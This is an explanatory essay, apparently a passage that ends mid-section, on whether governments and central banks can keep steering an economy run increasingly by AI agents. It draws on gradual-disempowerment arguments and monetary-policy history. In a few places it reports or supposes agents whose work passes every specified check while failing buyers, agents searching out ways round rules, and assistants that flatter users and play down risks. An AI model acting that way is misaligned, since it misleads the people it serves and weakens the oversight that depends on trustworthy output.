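# Can humans keep steering an economy run increasingly by AI agents? Evidence from nine cases of economic control

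## What steering an economy requires, and why AI agents might make it harder

Governments, central banks and regulators use economic policy to change how an economy behaves. A lever is anything they can set or order to change that behaviour, such as an interest rate, a tax, a rule or a ban. A finance ministry cannot decide how many houses a country will build next year, but it can change the tax on building them, which slightly shifts the decisions of many builders, lenders and families. Steering power is the ability of human institutions to change where an economy is heading, on purpose and in time.

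People have made nearly all the decisions that those levers influence. Companies are now handing some of these decisions to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and make decisions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. If agents come to do most of the producing, pricing, trading and managing, an economy might move away from what people want while parliaments, courts and central banks still formally govern it. Could those institutions steer it back?

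Suppose AI agents at a freight company set the prices, plan the routes and choose the suppliers. They buy demand forecasts from a second company that is also run by agents. That company rents computing from a third, whose agents order chips, sign electricity contracts and commission new data centres. The freight company, in turn, earns much of its revenue hauling equipment to the building sites. All three companies grow. Each has human shareholders and a human board, files its accounts and obeys the law. But they employ hardly anyone, and less and less of what they produce goes to households or clinics. Household electricity bills rise because the data centres add to demand for the same power. Nobody planned this, and no single transaction looks wrong. This is an example of drift, a sustained shift of economic activity away from what serves people, even if measured output grows.

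### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the ability to steer an economy without any AI system trying to seize power. It hypothesises that they would lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing human work and judgement.

They start from the observation that the economy is at present mostly people making things for other people. US consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, the total value of what the country produces in a year, and for over a century about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Markets don't guarantee this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a trade in human beings persists today because there is demand for it.

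People keep the system roughly serving their interests in two ways. They influence it deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott, and choose what to buy and whom to work for. They also influence it without anyone intending it, because firms and states need them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. A firm that needs workers has to offer what workers will accept, and a firm that needs customers has to make what customers want. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing.

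When AI agents replace people, both the deliberate and the automatic pressure people exert on the economy weaken. A strike has little force against a firm that can run more copies of an agent. An industry that most people would be ashamed to work in can use agents instead. Household boycotts matter less as households' share of total spending falls, which it will if their income came from wages. The automatic pressure weakens less visibly, because a firm or government that no longer needs people's work has one less reason to look after them. The rewards for harming people remain, and AI systems may pursue them more effectively than human staff did. For example, a lender that earns most from customers who misunderstand its fees could set agents to look for such customers all day.

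Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms along this path. A company that insists on human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that gives it up. Copying a trained agent costs only the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing a person also brings minimum wages, safety law and social security contributions, with little equivalent for an agent. Once people think a machine will take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which leaves employers shorter of skilled staff and more willing to automate.

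Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income would not solve the problem. A government that lived on those profits would depend less on its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do, while citizens would come to depend on its payments. Companies enriched by automation could also spend some of the money lobbying for more of it. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

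This argument relies on a mechanism rather than historical precedent, since every economy so far has needed people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic pressure is hard to appreciate because no one has seen an economy without it.

### Objections: who ends up in charge, and how fast

The step from lost wages to lost influence is the most doubtful one, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes it, arguing that people who earn nothing from work may still own assets. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%.

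The critic expects this to leave a small number of people with extreme wealth and power. Even that elite would probably lose control only if AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their owners did not intend. The critic worries most about systems that seek power for themselves. With truthful AI advisers to warn them, the few heads of government and chief executives at the top would have strong reason to make a deal before competition ruined them all. The critic guesses that everyone losing control of well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

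That seriously weakens the claim that humanity as a whole ends up powerless, but it weakens the worry about steering much less. If a few hundred owners set the goals of an agent-run economy, voters and central banks have still lost control of it, and most people have to live with the result. The tax remedy also depends on a government that can find the income and wants to share it.

The critic also considers the opposing case fairly and finds it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about twenty leading AI companies, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models, compete for customers by offering assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on the truth deploy AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy. The AI systems are somewhat misaligned, though none seeks power.

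The critic also objects that, because the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it is under way and can respond then, with AI to help them. This is partly an empirical claim about how well institutions respond to slow problems, and economic history offers some evidence on that.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute the timetable. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the pace of transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, they argue, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a widening gap between work that is easy to verify, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research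 papers by leading agents. Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

If they are right that adoption will be slow, institutions have longer to act. But the direction of change may be the same, because slow adoption leaves the competitive pressure unchanged. Legislatures and regulators are also among the organisations that change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions a source of stability but also say that these institutions need serious reform.

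### How far things have gone by late 2026

Almost all the available figures are about whether firms use AI. A firm whose staff ask a chatbot to tidy their emails counts as using it, but is very different from a firm whose agents set prices and pick suppliers.

The broadest measure for the United States is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures that put the latest share at 25.0% of establishments, with 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago. Large firms use AI much more, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which charts the same survey, gives a share of 40.7% for those with 250 or more employees. The long-run trend is hard to read because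 the survey question changed. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function.

Surveys of executives report much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, put regular use in at least one business function at nearly nine in ten. Part of the gap arises because the Census sample includes firms with one to four employees. Use is still modest, with the executives in *Firm Data on AI* averaging an hour and a half a week with AI.

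The pattern is similar among employees. The polling company Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of American workers do not use AI regularly, while the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

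Figures on agents are scarcer. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling AI agents in some part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" can mean giving coding agents to a team of programmers, so these figures are weak evidence of who makes the decisions. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) measures this more directly. Of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% let some changes to their live systems go ahead on automated checks without human review, or are preparing to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Such a large change in one month, in a trade publication's survey, may partly reflect who responded, but it suggests that firms are taking authority back from agents.

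AI's effects on jobs have been small so far. Tabarrok quotes the Census Bureau's supplement for November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. But Goldman's economists find that sectors with more AI adoption have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. They have counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI since May 2023, compared with an estimated 319,000 extra construction jobs linked to data centres since 2022.

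So the freight company in the example is still imaginary, or at least too rare for these surveys to detect. The surveys are also poorly designed to detect such companies as they emerge, because a percentage of establishments gives a bakery the same weight as a bank, and a firm can hand most of its decisions to AI agents without dismissing anyone.

### Why GDP might not show the drift

GDP adds up what buyers pay for finished goods and services, including what firms spend on new buildings, machines and software. It leaves out services that one firm buys from another and uses up, such as the freight company's forecasts, to avoid counting them twice. Agents therefore cannot inflate GDP just by trading such services with each other. But each data centre they commission counts as investment, just as a hospital does. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that growth could look healthy while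 ever more of it goes to AI operations. Goldman estimates that US investment in AI hardware is already $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. This is not evidence of drift, since people ordered the hardware and expect to sell its services mostly to other people. But GDP includes the full price of new data centres and hardware long before anyone can tell how useful they will be.

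Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, examine a different failure, in which buyers pay for work that is not what they wanted. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it takes the time of a person with enough experience to judge. Their model compares these two costs to sort all work into four zones.

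| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper and checking does not, more work moves into the runaway risk zone. A firm that deploys agents there gains immediately, while other people bear much of the cost of any failure, so it is profitable to deploy agents without checking their work. The agents' output then meets every measure the buyer specified but doesn't do what the buyer wanted. Catalini and colleagues call this counterfeit utility. They call an economy full of it a hollow economy, in which measured output is high but real usefulness falls and people have less and less control.

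Suppose a company buys custom software from an agent-run developer for $1 million. The software passes all its tests but fails badly in its third year. GDP includes the $1 million as investment in the year of purchase, and it also includes the replacement when the company buys one. The total doesn't show that the first purchase was a mistake.

Catalini and colleagues add that there may be fewer people who can competently check AI work just when firms need more of them. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, which is the work agents take first. Senior staff turn what they know into training data for the AI systems that replace them. Using AI to check AI helps less than it seems to, because similar systems tend to have the same blind spots.

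How pessimistic to be about this depends on whether checking will keep requiring human hours. Where a machine can test the result reliably, as with much routine software, the gap need not widen. Catalini and colleagues describe a good outcome, the augmented economy, in which investment in verification keeps up with the agents. The pullback Plumb describes is also some evidence against the prediction that firms will deploy what they cannot check. If the pullback is real, some firms have noticed the risk and are holding back voluntarily.

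### Five conditions for correcting an economy

Correcting drift depends on a feedback loop, a process whose result acts back on its cause. Some loops damp a change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating once a room gets warm. Others amplify it, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal frightens more depositors into withdrawing. An institution that steers an economy tries to create a damping loop, which works only if five conditions hold at once. Past attempts, from the interest-rate rises that began in 1979 to the US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026, provide evidence on each condition.

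1. Someone in a position to act sees the problem. GDP and employment may both look fine during drift, so this takes other measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount they spend without supervision.

2. The lever reaches the behaviour. Economists call the route policy transmission: the chain of responses by which a change in a lever reaches prices, spending, jobs and investment. When a central bank raises its interest rate, commercial banks charge more for loans, a family puts off buying a house, and a builder hires fewer people. Every link there is a person or a firm reacting to a cost. An agent-run firm that pays for its expansion out of profits and employs almost nobody would feel little of it.

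3. The correction arrives in time. The delay is the whole stretch from the start of a problem to the moment a correction takes effect, including the months in which officials argue about whether there is a problem. What counts as too long depends on how fast the thing is moving. A late correction can do harm of its own if it lands after conditions have turned, because it then pushes the economy further the way it was already going.

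4. The correction survives adaptation. People and firms look for ways round a rule, and they revise their expectations once they understand a policy, so a relationship that held in past data may fail when a government leans on it (economists know this as the Lucas critique). AI agents could search for such ways round faster than any compliance department. They may also be easier to test beforehand than people are.

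5. Those in charge remain able and willing to use the lever. Ability covers legal authority, competent staff, and a regulated party that cannot simply leave or refuse. Willingness is where Kulveit and colleagues' argument and their critic's meet. The critic counts on governments to tax the income from AI and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would go on doing so for citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

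## Interest rates: from the 1979–82 disinflation to the AI investment boom

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, voted unanimously to raise its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) reports that inflation was 3.4% in August and had been above the Fed's 2% goal for more than five and a half years. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor who voted for the rise, attributes part of the inflationary pressure to AI. Companies are building data centres now, which takes workers, electricity and materials away from other uses, while the productivity gains that might eventually lower prices have not yet arrived.

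Economists have studied interest rates more closely than almost any other policy tool. The record suggests that a central bank can slow total spending if it persists for two or three years and accepts the job losses. It has much less control over which spending slows, and drift depends on what an economy produces as well as how much it spends.

### How a rate rise spreads

The Fed directly controls only the rate on very short loans between financial institutions. Everything else follows from how other people respond.

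Borrowing costs respond quickly. A rise from 6% to 7% adds about $200 to the monthly payment on a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage. Families planning to move and companies planning to borrow for a warehouse may wait when they see the higher cost.

When interest rates rise, shares, bonds and houses tend to lose value because future money is worth less today. A promise of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 today at 4% interest, but about $61 at 5%. Owners of these assets then spend less. Foreign savers also move money into dollars to earn the higher rate, which pushes up the dollar's exchange rate. Imports get cheaper, and American exporters lose orders.

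Banks also lend less when the Fed raises rates. They usually raise deposit rates more slowly than the Fed raises its own rate, so some customers move their savings elsewhere. Banks that lose these cheap deposits then cut back on loans.

These effects take time to reach wages. Firms with fewer orders hire less, so families spend less in shops, which then hire less too. Employers no longer need to offer large pay rises, so their costs grow more slowly and they raise prices by less. The process can be shorter if firms and unions believe inflation will fall, because they then settle for smaller increases before anyone loses a job.

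Interest rates change how much people produce only because prices and wages move slowly. If every price and wage could change within an hour, then when a rate rise made customers reluctant to buy, sellers and workers would cut what they charge until everything sold again. Builders would put up the same houses and employ the same people, at lower prices and wages. In reality, a builder has signed contracts and employees resist pay cuts, so the builder lays people off instead.

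Most decisions to spend or save depend on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A borrower who pays 7% and expects 3% inflation faces a real rate of about 4%. When a central bank raises its own rate, it also raises the real rate for a year or more, but only because prices adjust slowly.

### The Volcker disinflation

The most famous test began on 6 October 1979, when Paul Volcker, the Fed's new chairman, announced a much tighter policy after a decade of failed attempts to bring inflation down for good. By early 1980, consumer prices were rising at nearly 15% a year. The Fed let rates drop during a short recession that spring, but inflation stayed high and it had to raise them again. Its main rate exceeded 19% in mid-1981, and mortgage rates passed 18% that autumn.

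Inflation had fallen below 4% by the end of 1982. Unemployment, which had been about 6% when Volcker made his announcement, reached 10.8%, then the highest since the Depression.

Economists measure the cost of a disinflation with the sacrifice ratio, the percentage of one year's output lost for each percentage point by which inflation falls. *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* (Laurence Ball, 1994) puts it at about 1.8 for the Volcker years, while Gregory Mankiw's textbook *Macroeconomics* gives 2.8. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much the country would have produced without the disinflation.

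The recession was deeper partly because people doubted that the Fed would keep fighting inflation. Two years after Volcker's announcement, investors still demanded more than 15% to lend to the US government for ten years, which makes sense only if they expected inflation to stay high or come back. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King (2005) argue in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation* that this doubt was largely why the recession was so deep.

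Homebuilders mailed pieces of lumber to Volcker in protest, and farmers drove their tractors to the Fed's headquarters. They had good reason, since both businesses run on borrowed money and the Fed's high interest rates worked by cutting their incomes and those of their employees. The policy also depended on a central bank willing to continue it for three years and on elected politicians who allowed it to.

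### How long the effect takes

The effect of a rate rise is hard to measure because central banks usually raise rates when the economy is already strong, so a simple comparison might suggest that high rates cause booms. To address this, Christina Romer and David Romer's 1989 paper *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* searched the minutes of the Fed's meetings for occasions when officials set out to reduce inflation and accepted that output would suffer. It found six between 1947 and 1979. Nearly three years after such a decision, industrial production was about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment was about two percentage points higher.

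Six cases are few, and Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez (1994) objected that some of them coincided with jumps in oil prices, which could have caused the recessions. In *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (2004), Romer and Romer instead took the changes the Fed intended to make in its rate from 1969 to 1996 and removed the part that its own forecasts of growth and inflation could explain. After an unexplained rise of one percentage point, industrial production fell by about 4% over two years. Prices hardly moved for almost two years and then fell steadily. Olivier Coibion (2012) found that the estimated effect on output was much smaller without the Volcker period, so this evidence depends more on that episode than it appears to.

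Romer and Romer returned to the archives for a 2023 study covering 1946 to 2016 and some later meetings. They found that after a shift to tight policy, unemployment typically rose by about 1.5 percentage points, peaking a little over two years after the shift. They concluded that the Fed had probably made another such shift in 2022, and they expected it to reduce output substantially in 2023 and 2024.

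The broadest evidence on timing comes from *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (Havranek and Rusnak, 2013), which pooled 67 published studies. On average, prices reached their lowest point 29 months after a rate rise, and a one-percentage-point rise lowered them by at most 0.9%. In rich countries the lag ranged from 25 to 50 months. It was longest where financial systems were most developed, perhaps because sophisticated banks and firms have more ways to protect themselves from rate changes. Better financial technology may therefore not make policy work faster.

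By that average, the rise of September 2026 would have its full effect on prices in early 2029.

### What happened in 2022–24

The Fed raised its rate from almost zero in March 2022 to above 5.25% by July 2023. Inflation on its preferred measure fell from about 7% to a little over 2% by September 2024, when the Fed started cutting rates. Unemployment rose only to around 4%, and output, which Romer and Romer had expected to decline, grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

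One explanation is that much of the inflation would have gone away on its own. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, traced most of the initial surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages. These eased as supply chains recovered. The Fed may still have helped by persuading people that high inflation would not last, but nobody can observe what they would have believed otherwise.

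Many American households were also insulated from higher interest rates because they had fixed their mortgages at very low rates. The average rate on existing mortgages rose by only about half a percentage point, while the rate on new ones climbed from about 3% to nearly 8%. The rise mainly affected people who wanted to move house.

In 2023, European Central Bank economists averaged several models and estimated that the bank's tightening would lower euro area inflation by about two percentage points a year in 2023–25, and growth by about one and a half points a year from 2022. The models' results varied widely. Each model compares the economy with a hypothetical one in which rates stayed low, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how rates affect the economy.

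The episode is therefore weaker evidence for the power of interest rates than the fall in inflation suggests. It does show that the same rate rise can affect people very differently depending on how they finance themselves, which matters a great deal for AI.

### An investment boom that rates hardly slow

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, ask whether a central bank can contain inflation during a technology boom without delaying the technology. They add technology adoption to a New Keynesian model, the standard kind in which prices and wages adjust slowly. A firm gains little from a new technology until it has built intangible capital, meaning trained staff and reorganised ways of working. To build this capital, it must take people and equipment away from making goods.

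Measured productivity therefore falls before it rises. The firm uses the same staff and machines but sells less, and the statistics do not count the reorganisation as output. Meanwhile, the firm needs extra labour, so wages and spending rise before there is more to buy, which pushes up inflation.

In the model, a permanent 1% improvement in the best available technology raises intangible investment by about 7% at once and lowers measured productivity by about 0.4%. If the central bank behaves as the Fed did from 1984 to 2019, hours worked rise by 1.4%. If it fights inflation aggressively, hours rise by 0.6% and inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less. But firms build nearly the same stock of intangible capital in both cases.

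They do so because Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan treat the technology and the intangible capital as strong complements, like left and right shoes. Someone who owns a left shoe wants one right shoe whether it costs $20 or $22. The result is the same when they model AI as automation that shifts income from workers to owners of capital. Tight monetary policy slows output and hours worked but has little effect on the pace of automation.

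This result depends heavily on the strength of the complementarity, which Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan chose themselves. They estimated the model's other parameters on data that end before the AI boom. A firm that can easily choose between a big AI project and a small one might be much more sensitive to interest rates.

An earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), reaches a different conclusion because its model lets interest rates affect how intensively firms use machines and labour. In that model, looser policy can produce a boom by encouraging automation, with little effect on employment or inflation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly warns that higher rates today could hold back investment that would later relieve the pressure on prices.

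Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan check their model against regulatory records of individual loans from large US banks. They compare firms in industries that supply the AI buildout, such as computing hardware and digital services, with other borrowers at the same bank. From the start of 2023, investment credit to the AI suppliers grew about 6% more than credit to the other borrowers, even though the suppliers' loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more.

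This fits the model, and they seem right to call it suggestive. On a wet day, shops may sell more umbrellas at higher prices, but that doesn't mean buyers ignore the price. In the same way, an AI boom would make suppliers want more credit and allow banks to charge more for it. We can't tell from the data how much these firms would have borrowed if rates had stayed low, and it might have been far more.

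The data also cover only part of the boom. The borrowers supply AI infrastructure, whereas the model is about firms that adopt AI. A credit commitment is only permission to borrow, and bank records miss investment funded by profits, bonds or private lenders. The finding shows that lending to one part of the boom held up while rates were high, but it doesn't estimate how strongly rates affect AI investment.

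### Total demand and what gets built

If the model is even roughly right, a central bank may be able to restrain total spending, and with it inflation and overtime, while having almost no influence on whether the economy builds data centres or homes.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres may rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. Total US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. Yet investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk. High interest rates are one cause. Data centres also drive up the cost of building materials and may attract money that would otherwise have gone into homes.

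A rate rise intended to cool an AI boom may mainly slow housebuilding. Total demand then slows as planned and inflation may fall, but AI accounts for a larger share of the remaining demand. If the economy is already drifting, the rate rise could make the drift worse.

The Fed does not regard this as its job. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Cook's speech of 28 September: "Our tools are too blunt to target narrow sectors". Cook expects the surge in chip, computer and software prices to ease as supply catches up, and says it could be a mistake to fight it with interest rates. She is more concerned about pressure that spreads through construction, labour and energy to the rest of the economy.

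In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) use a model written at the Bank of Canada to study how a single interest rate affects an economy in which only one of two sectors adopts AI. That sector needs fewer workers, and because wages don't fall, some lose their jobs. The central bank can cut rates to raise demand for that sector's output, but this also raises demand in the other sector, where everyone already has work, so prices rise there instead.

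Restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 1.48 percentage points if AI makes workers more productive at their existing tasks. If AI takes over those tasks instead, a change with the same effect on output requires a cut of 3.34 points, and inflation is higher as a result.

Brault and colleagues also find that average inflation can look stable despite the disruption. When AI raises workers' productivity across a large part of the economy, falling prices there cancel out rising prices elsewhere, so a central bank that watches only the average would see no problem. They add that a central bank that fully protects jobs through low rates may only postpone unavoidable changes.

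Interest rates could affect AI investment more in the next few years. When technology companies paid for data centres out of their profits, a rate rise did not increase their borrowing costs, although it did let them earn more by saving the money instead. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that they now rely increasingly on debt. The Fortune commentary cites Morgan Stanley's projection of nearly $3 trillion in AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, of which about $1.5 trillion would have to come from outside the companies.

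In the speech *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, expects tighter finance to hurt both the firms that produce AI and those that use it. But he also describes how optimism can sustain a boom by making finance easy, until a loss of confidence causes a crash. This makes interest rates a poor way to steer investment, because a rise might do almost nothing for two years and then, combined with bad news, stop far more of it than anyone intended.

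### If software resets prices at once

Interest rates affect real activity because prices and wages are slow, so software that changes prices continually could alter how the lever works. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, sets this out with a standard formula for how strongly a change in firms' costs feeds into inflation:

λ = ((1 − θ) / θ) × (1 − βθ) × (1 − Ω) × Θ

Here θ is the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged in a given period, and β is the weight firms put on future profits. Ω measures how closely firms follow their competitors' prices, and Θ reflects how shared costs, such as a common supplier's bill, weaken each firm's reason to reprice.

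With β at 0.99, the first two terms multiply to about 0.09 if a quarter of firms reprice every three months, and to about 0.5 if half do. If the last two terms stay fixed, costs feed into inflation almost six times as strongly in the second case.

Faster price adjustment would let a central bank reduce inflation with fewer job losses per percentage point, because prices would respond sooner to weaker demand. But it would also reduce the bank's influence over real activity, since sellers who can cut prices immediately have less reason to cut production. If every price and wage adjusted at once, the Fed could still hit its 2% inflation target but would have no influence on output or employment.

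Wages would normally prevent this because they adjust slowly even where shop prices change quickly, but they matter less in a firm with hardly any staff. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a model in which automation makes inflation more sensitive to economic activity, because capital, whose price adjusts freely, replaces labour, whose price does not. An agent-run company whose main costs are computing and electricity bought at hourly prices would be an extreme case.

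Lenzu does not predict whether AI will raise or lower Ω. AI tools that track competitors closely could raise it, making firms hesitate to change prices unless others do too. But the tools might also lower it by making markets more transparent and bringing in new competitors.

The evidence so far is thin, and it mostly predates AI agents. Alberto Cavallo (2018), in *More Amazon Effects*, studied prices at large American retailers that sell both online and in shops. The time a typical price lasted fell sharply, from about 6.7 months in 2008–10, but was still about 3.7 months in 2014–17. The change was greatest for goods that shoppers could easily find on Amazon.

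Jonathan Adams and colleagues, in *The Rise of AI Pricing* (2024), studied monetary policy more directly. They used job advertisements that mentioned both pricing and AI skills to identify firms that set prices with AI. When the Fed surprised investors, these firms' shares moved more than those of other firms. This suggests that AI pricing changes a firm's exposure to interest rates, though the adopters were already larger and more productive. The result doesn't show that their prices respond faster.

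### If agents move the deposits

Most people leave their savings in an account that pays less than they could earn elsewhere. An AI agent that checked rates every morning and moved the money would end this. Banks would have to match each Fed rate rise almost immediately, and savers would earn the higher rate within days.

Online banks give a hint of how much difference this might make. Isil Erel and colleagues (2023) found that when the Fed raised its rate by one percentage point, online banks increased their deposit rates by 30 basis points more than traditional banks did, and deposits flowed towards them.

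The effect on lending is harder to predict. When the Fed tightens, banks now cut loans partly because they keep deposit rates low and lose depositors. If they always had to pay the market rate, fewer depositors would leave, and this reason for cutting loans might weaken. But banks would also lose the cheap, stable funding that lets them make long loans at fixed rates. A rapid series of rate rises could then bankrupt some of them.

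Silicon Valley Bank failed in much this way in March 2023, after rising rates cut the value of its long-term bonds. Its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next. These customers were people using phones, and many of them talked to one another. AI agents that followed similar rules could withdraw deposits even faster.

Lenzu sees a related danger in lending. He cites research on Italian banks which found that AI credit scoring increased the supply of loans in normal times but made it contract more in crises. If many lenders rely on similar models, they may all stop lending at the same time. A rate rise would then act faster, but the central bank could not easily predict how strong its effect would be.

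### If less income reaches wage earners

After a conventional rate cut, much of the extra spending comes from people who find work and spend their wages. Fornaro and Wolf examine what happens when automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it.

Their model assumes that workers spend all their wages. Whatever workers do not earn goes to owners, so total output has to satisfy a simple condition:

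output = (owners' consumption + investment) / capital's share of income

Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Automation then raises the amount the economy can produce by 10% and capital's share of income from 40% to 43%, while the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. In the model, owners' consumption and investment together remain at 40, so output falls to 40 / 0.43, or about 93, and wages fall from 60 to 53. Output falls by 7% despite the increase in capacity because total spending is too low.

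Fornaro and Wolf call this an AI slump. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores that its former employees were other firms' customers. A central bank that cuts rates enough can turn the same automation into a boom. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not forecasting a slump, and their numbers are illustrative.

The equation also implies that rate cuts would raise output less if capital's share were higher. With capital's share at 40%, an extra $1 of investment supports $2.50 of output, because workers spend what they earn from it and so create more work. At 80%, the same $1 would support only $1.25. Lenzu suggests that the response may also be weaker because people who are uncertain about their jobs may save more whatever the interest rate is.

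Inflation is above target and AI investment is adding to demand, so current conditions do not resemble the slump. One explanation, from Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, is that automation initially raises employment and consumption when firms must first spend heavily on reorganising themselves. Demand could still weaken once the investment is complete. In their model, demand also weakens if the hoped-for technology never arrives, because firms then have more intangible capital than they need and cut back. Fornaro and Wolf likewise expect the interest rate consistent with full employment to rise at first and fall later.

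Lane adds that if a central bank causes a recession to bring inflation down, firms under pressure may replace workers with AI and not hire them back. Most workers who lost their jobs under Volcker could hope that employers would need them again when rates fell. If that were no longer true, the sacrifice ratio from earlier episodes would understate the losses from disinflation.

Cutting rates in a slump also has limits. Fornaro and Wolf find that protecting jobs early in the process raises inflation, because firms will employ everyone only if real wages fall, and when pay is slow to fall, that requires higher prices. Later, demand may be so weak that the necessary interest rate is below zero, and central banks can hardly cut that far. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which make workers cheaper to hire and support their incomes without adding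 to inflation. This could work well while firms still have many tasks that only people can do, but it would do little in a company with almost no payroll left to subsidise.

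## The Phillips curve: what happened when policy relied on a past pattern

The Phillips curve is the best-known case of a past pattern failing once a government relied on it. Unemployment and inflation had usually moved in opposite directions, so in the 1960s many American policymakers came to believe that slightly higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* calls this a likely "false bargain", because keeping unemployment down would have required ever higher inflation.

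Workers and firms took years to adjust to the policy. AI agents that set prices and negotiate contracts might adjust in days, and economists may find their response harder to predict.

### How the pattern became a menu

In 1958 A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics, compared British wage growth with unemployment from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose quickly when unemployment was low, since employers had to compete for staff, and slowly or not at all when it was high. Roughly the same curve fitted the years before the First World War and after the Second, although trade unions had grown much stronger in between.

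Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow looked for a similar relationship in the United States two years later and, as Humphrey recounts in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve* (1986), named it after Phillips. The American data were much messier, but they drew a rough curve for prices and called it a menu. They guessed that stable prices would require about 5.5% unemployment, while 3% unemployment would mean inflation of about 4.5%.

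Samuelson and Solow warned that their menu of choices between inflation and unemployment covered only the next few years, and that policy itself could shift it. Later writers still often blamed them for encouraging inflation. Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, reviewed what economists wrote about the paper in the 1960s and found that they had not read it as encouraging inflation.

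The idea of a lasting trade-off still spread. The Employment Act of 1946 had committed the government to promoting employment, and officials who took that goal seriously found the idea attractive. According to Federal Reserve History, people saw unemployment as very damaging but sometimes saw inflation as more of an inconvenience.

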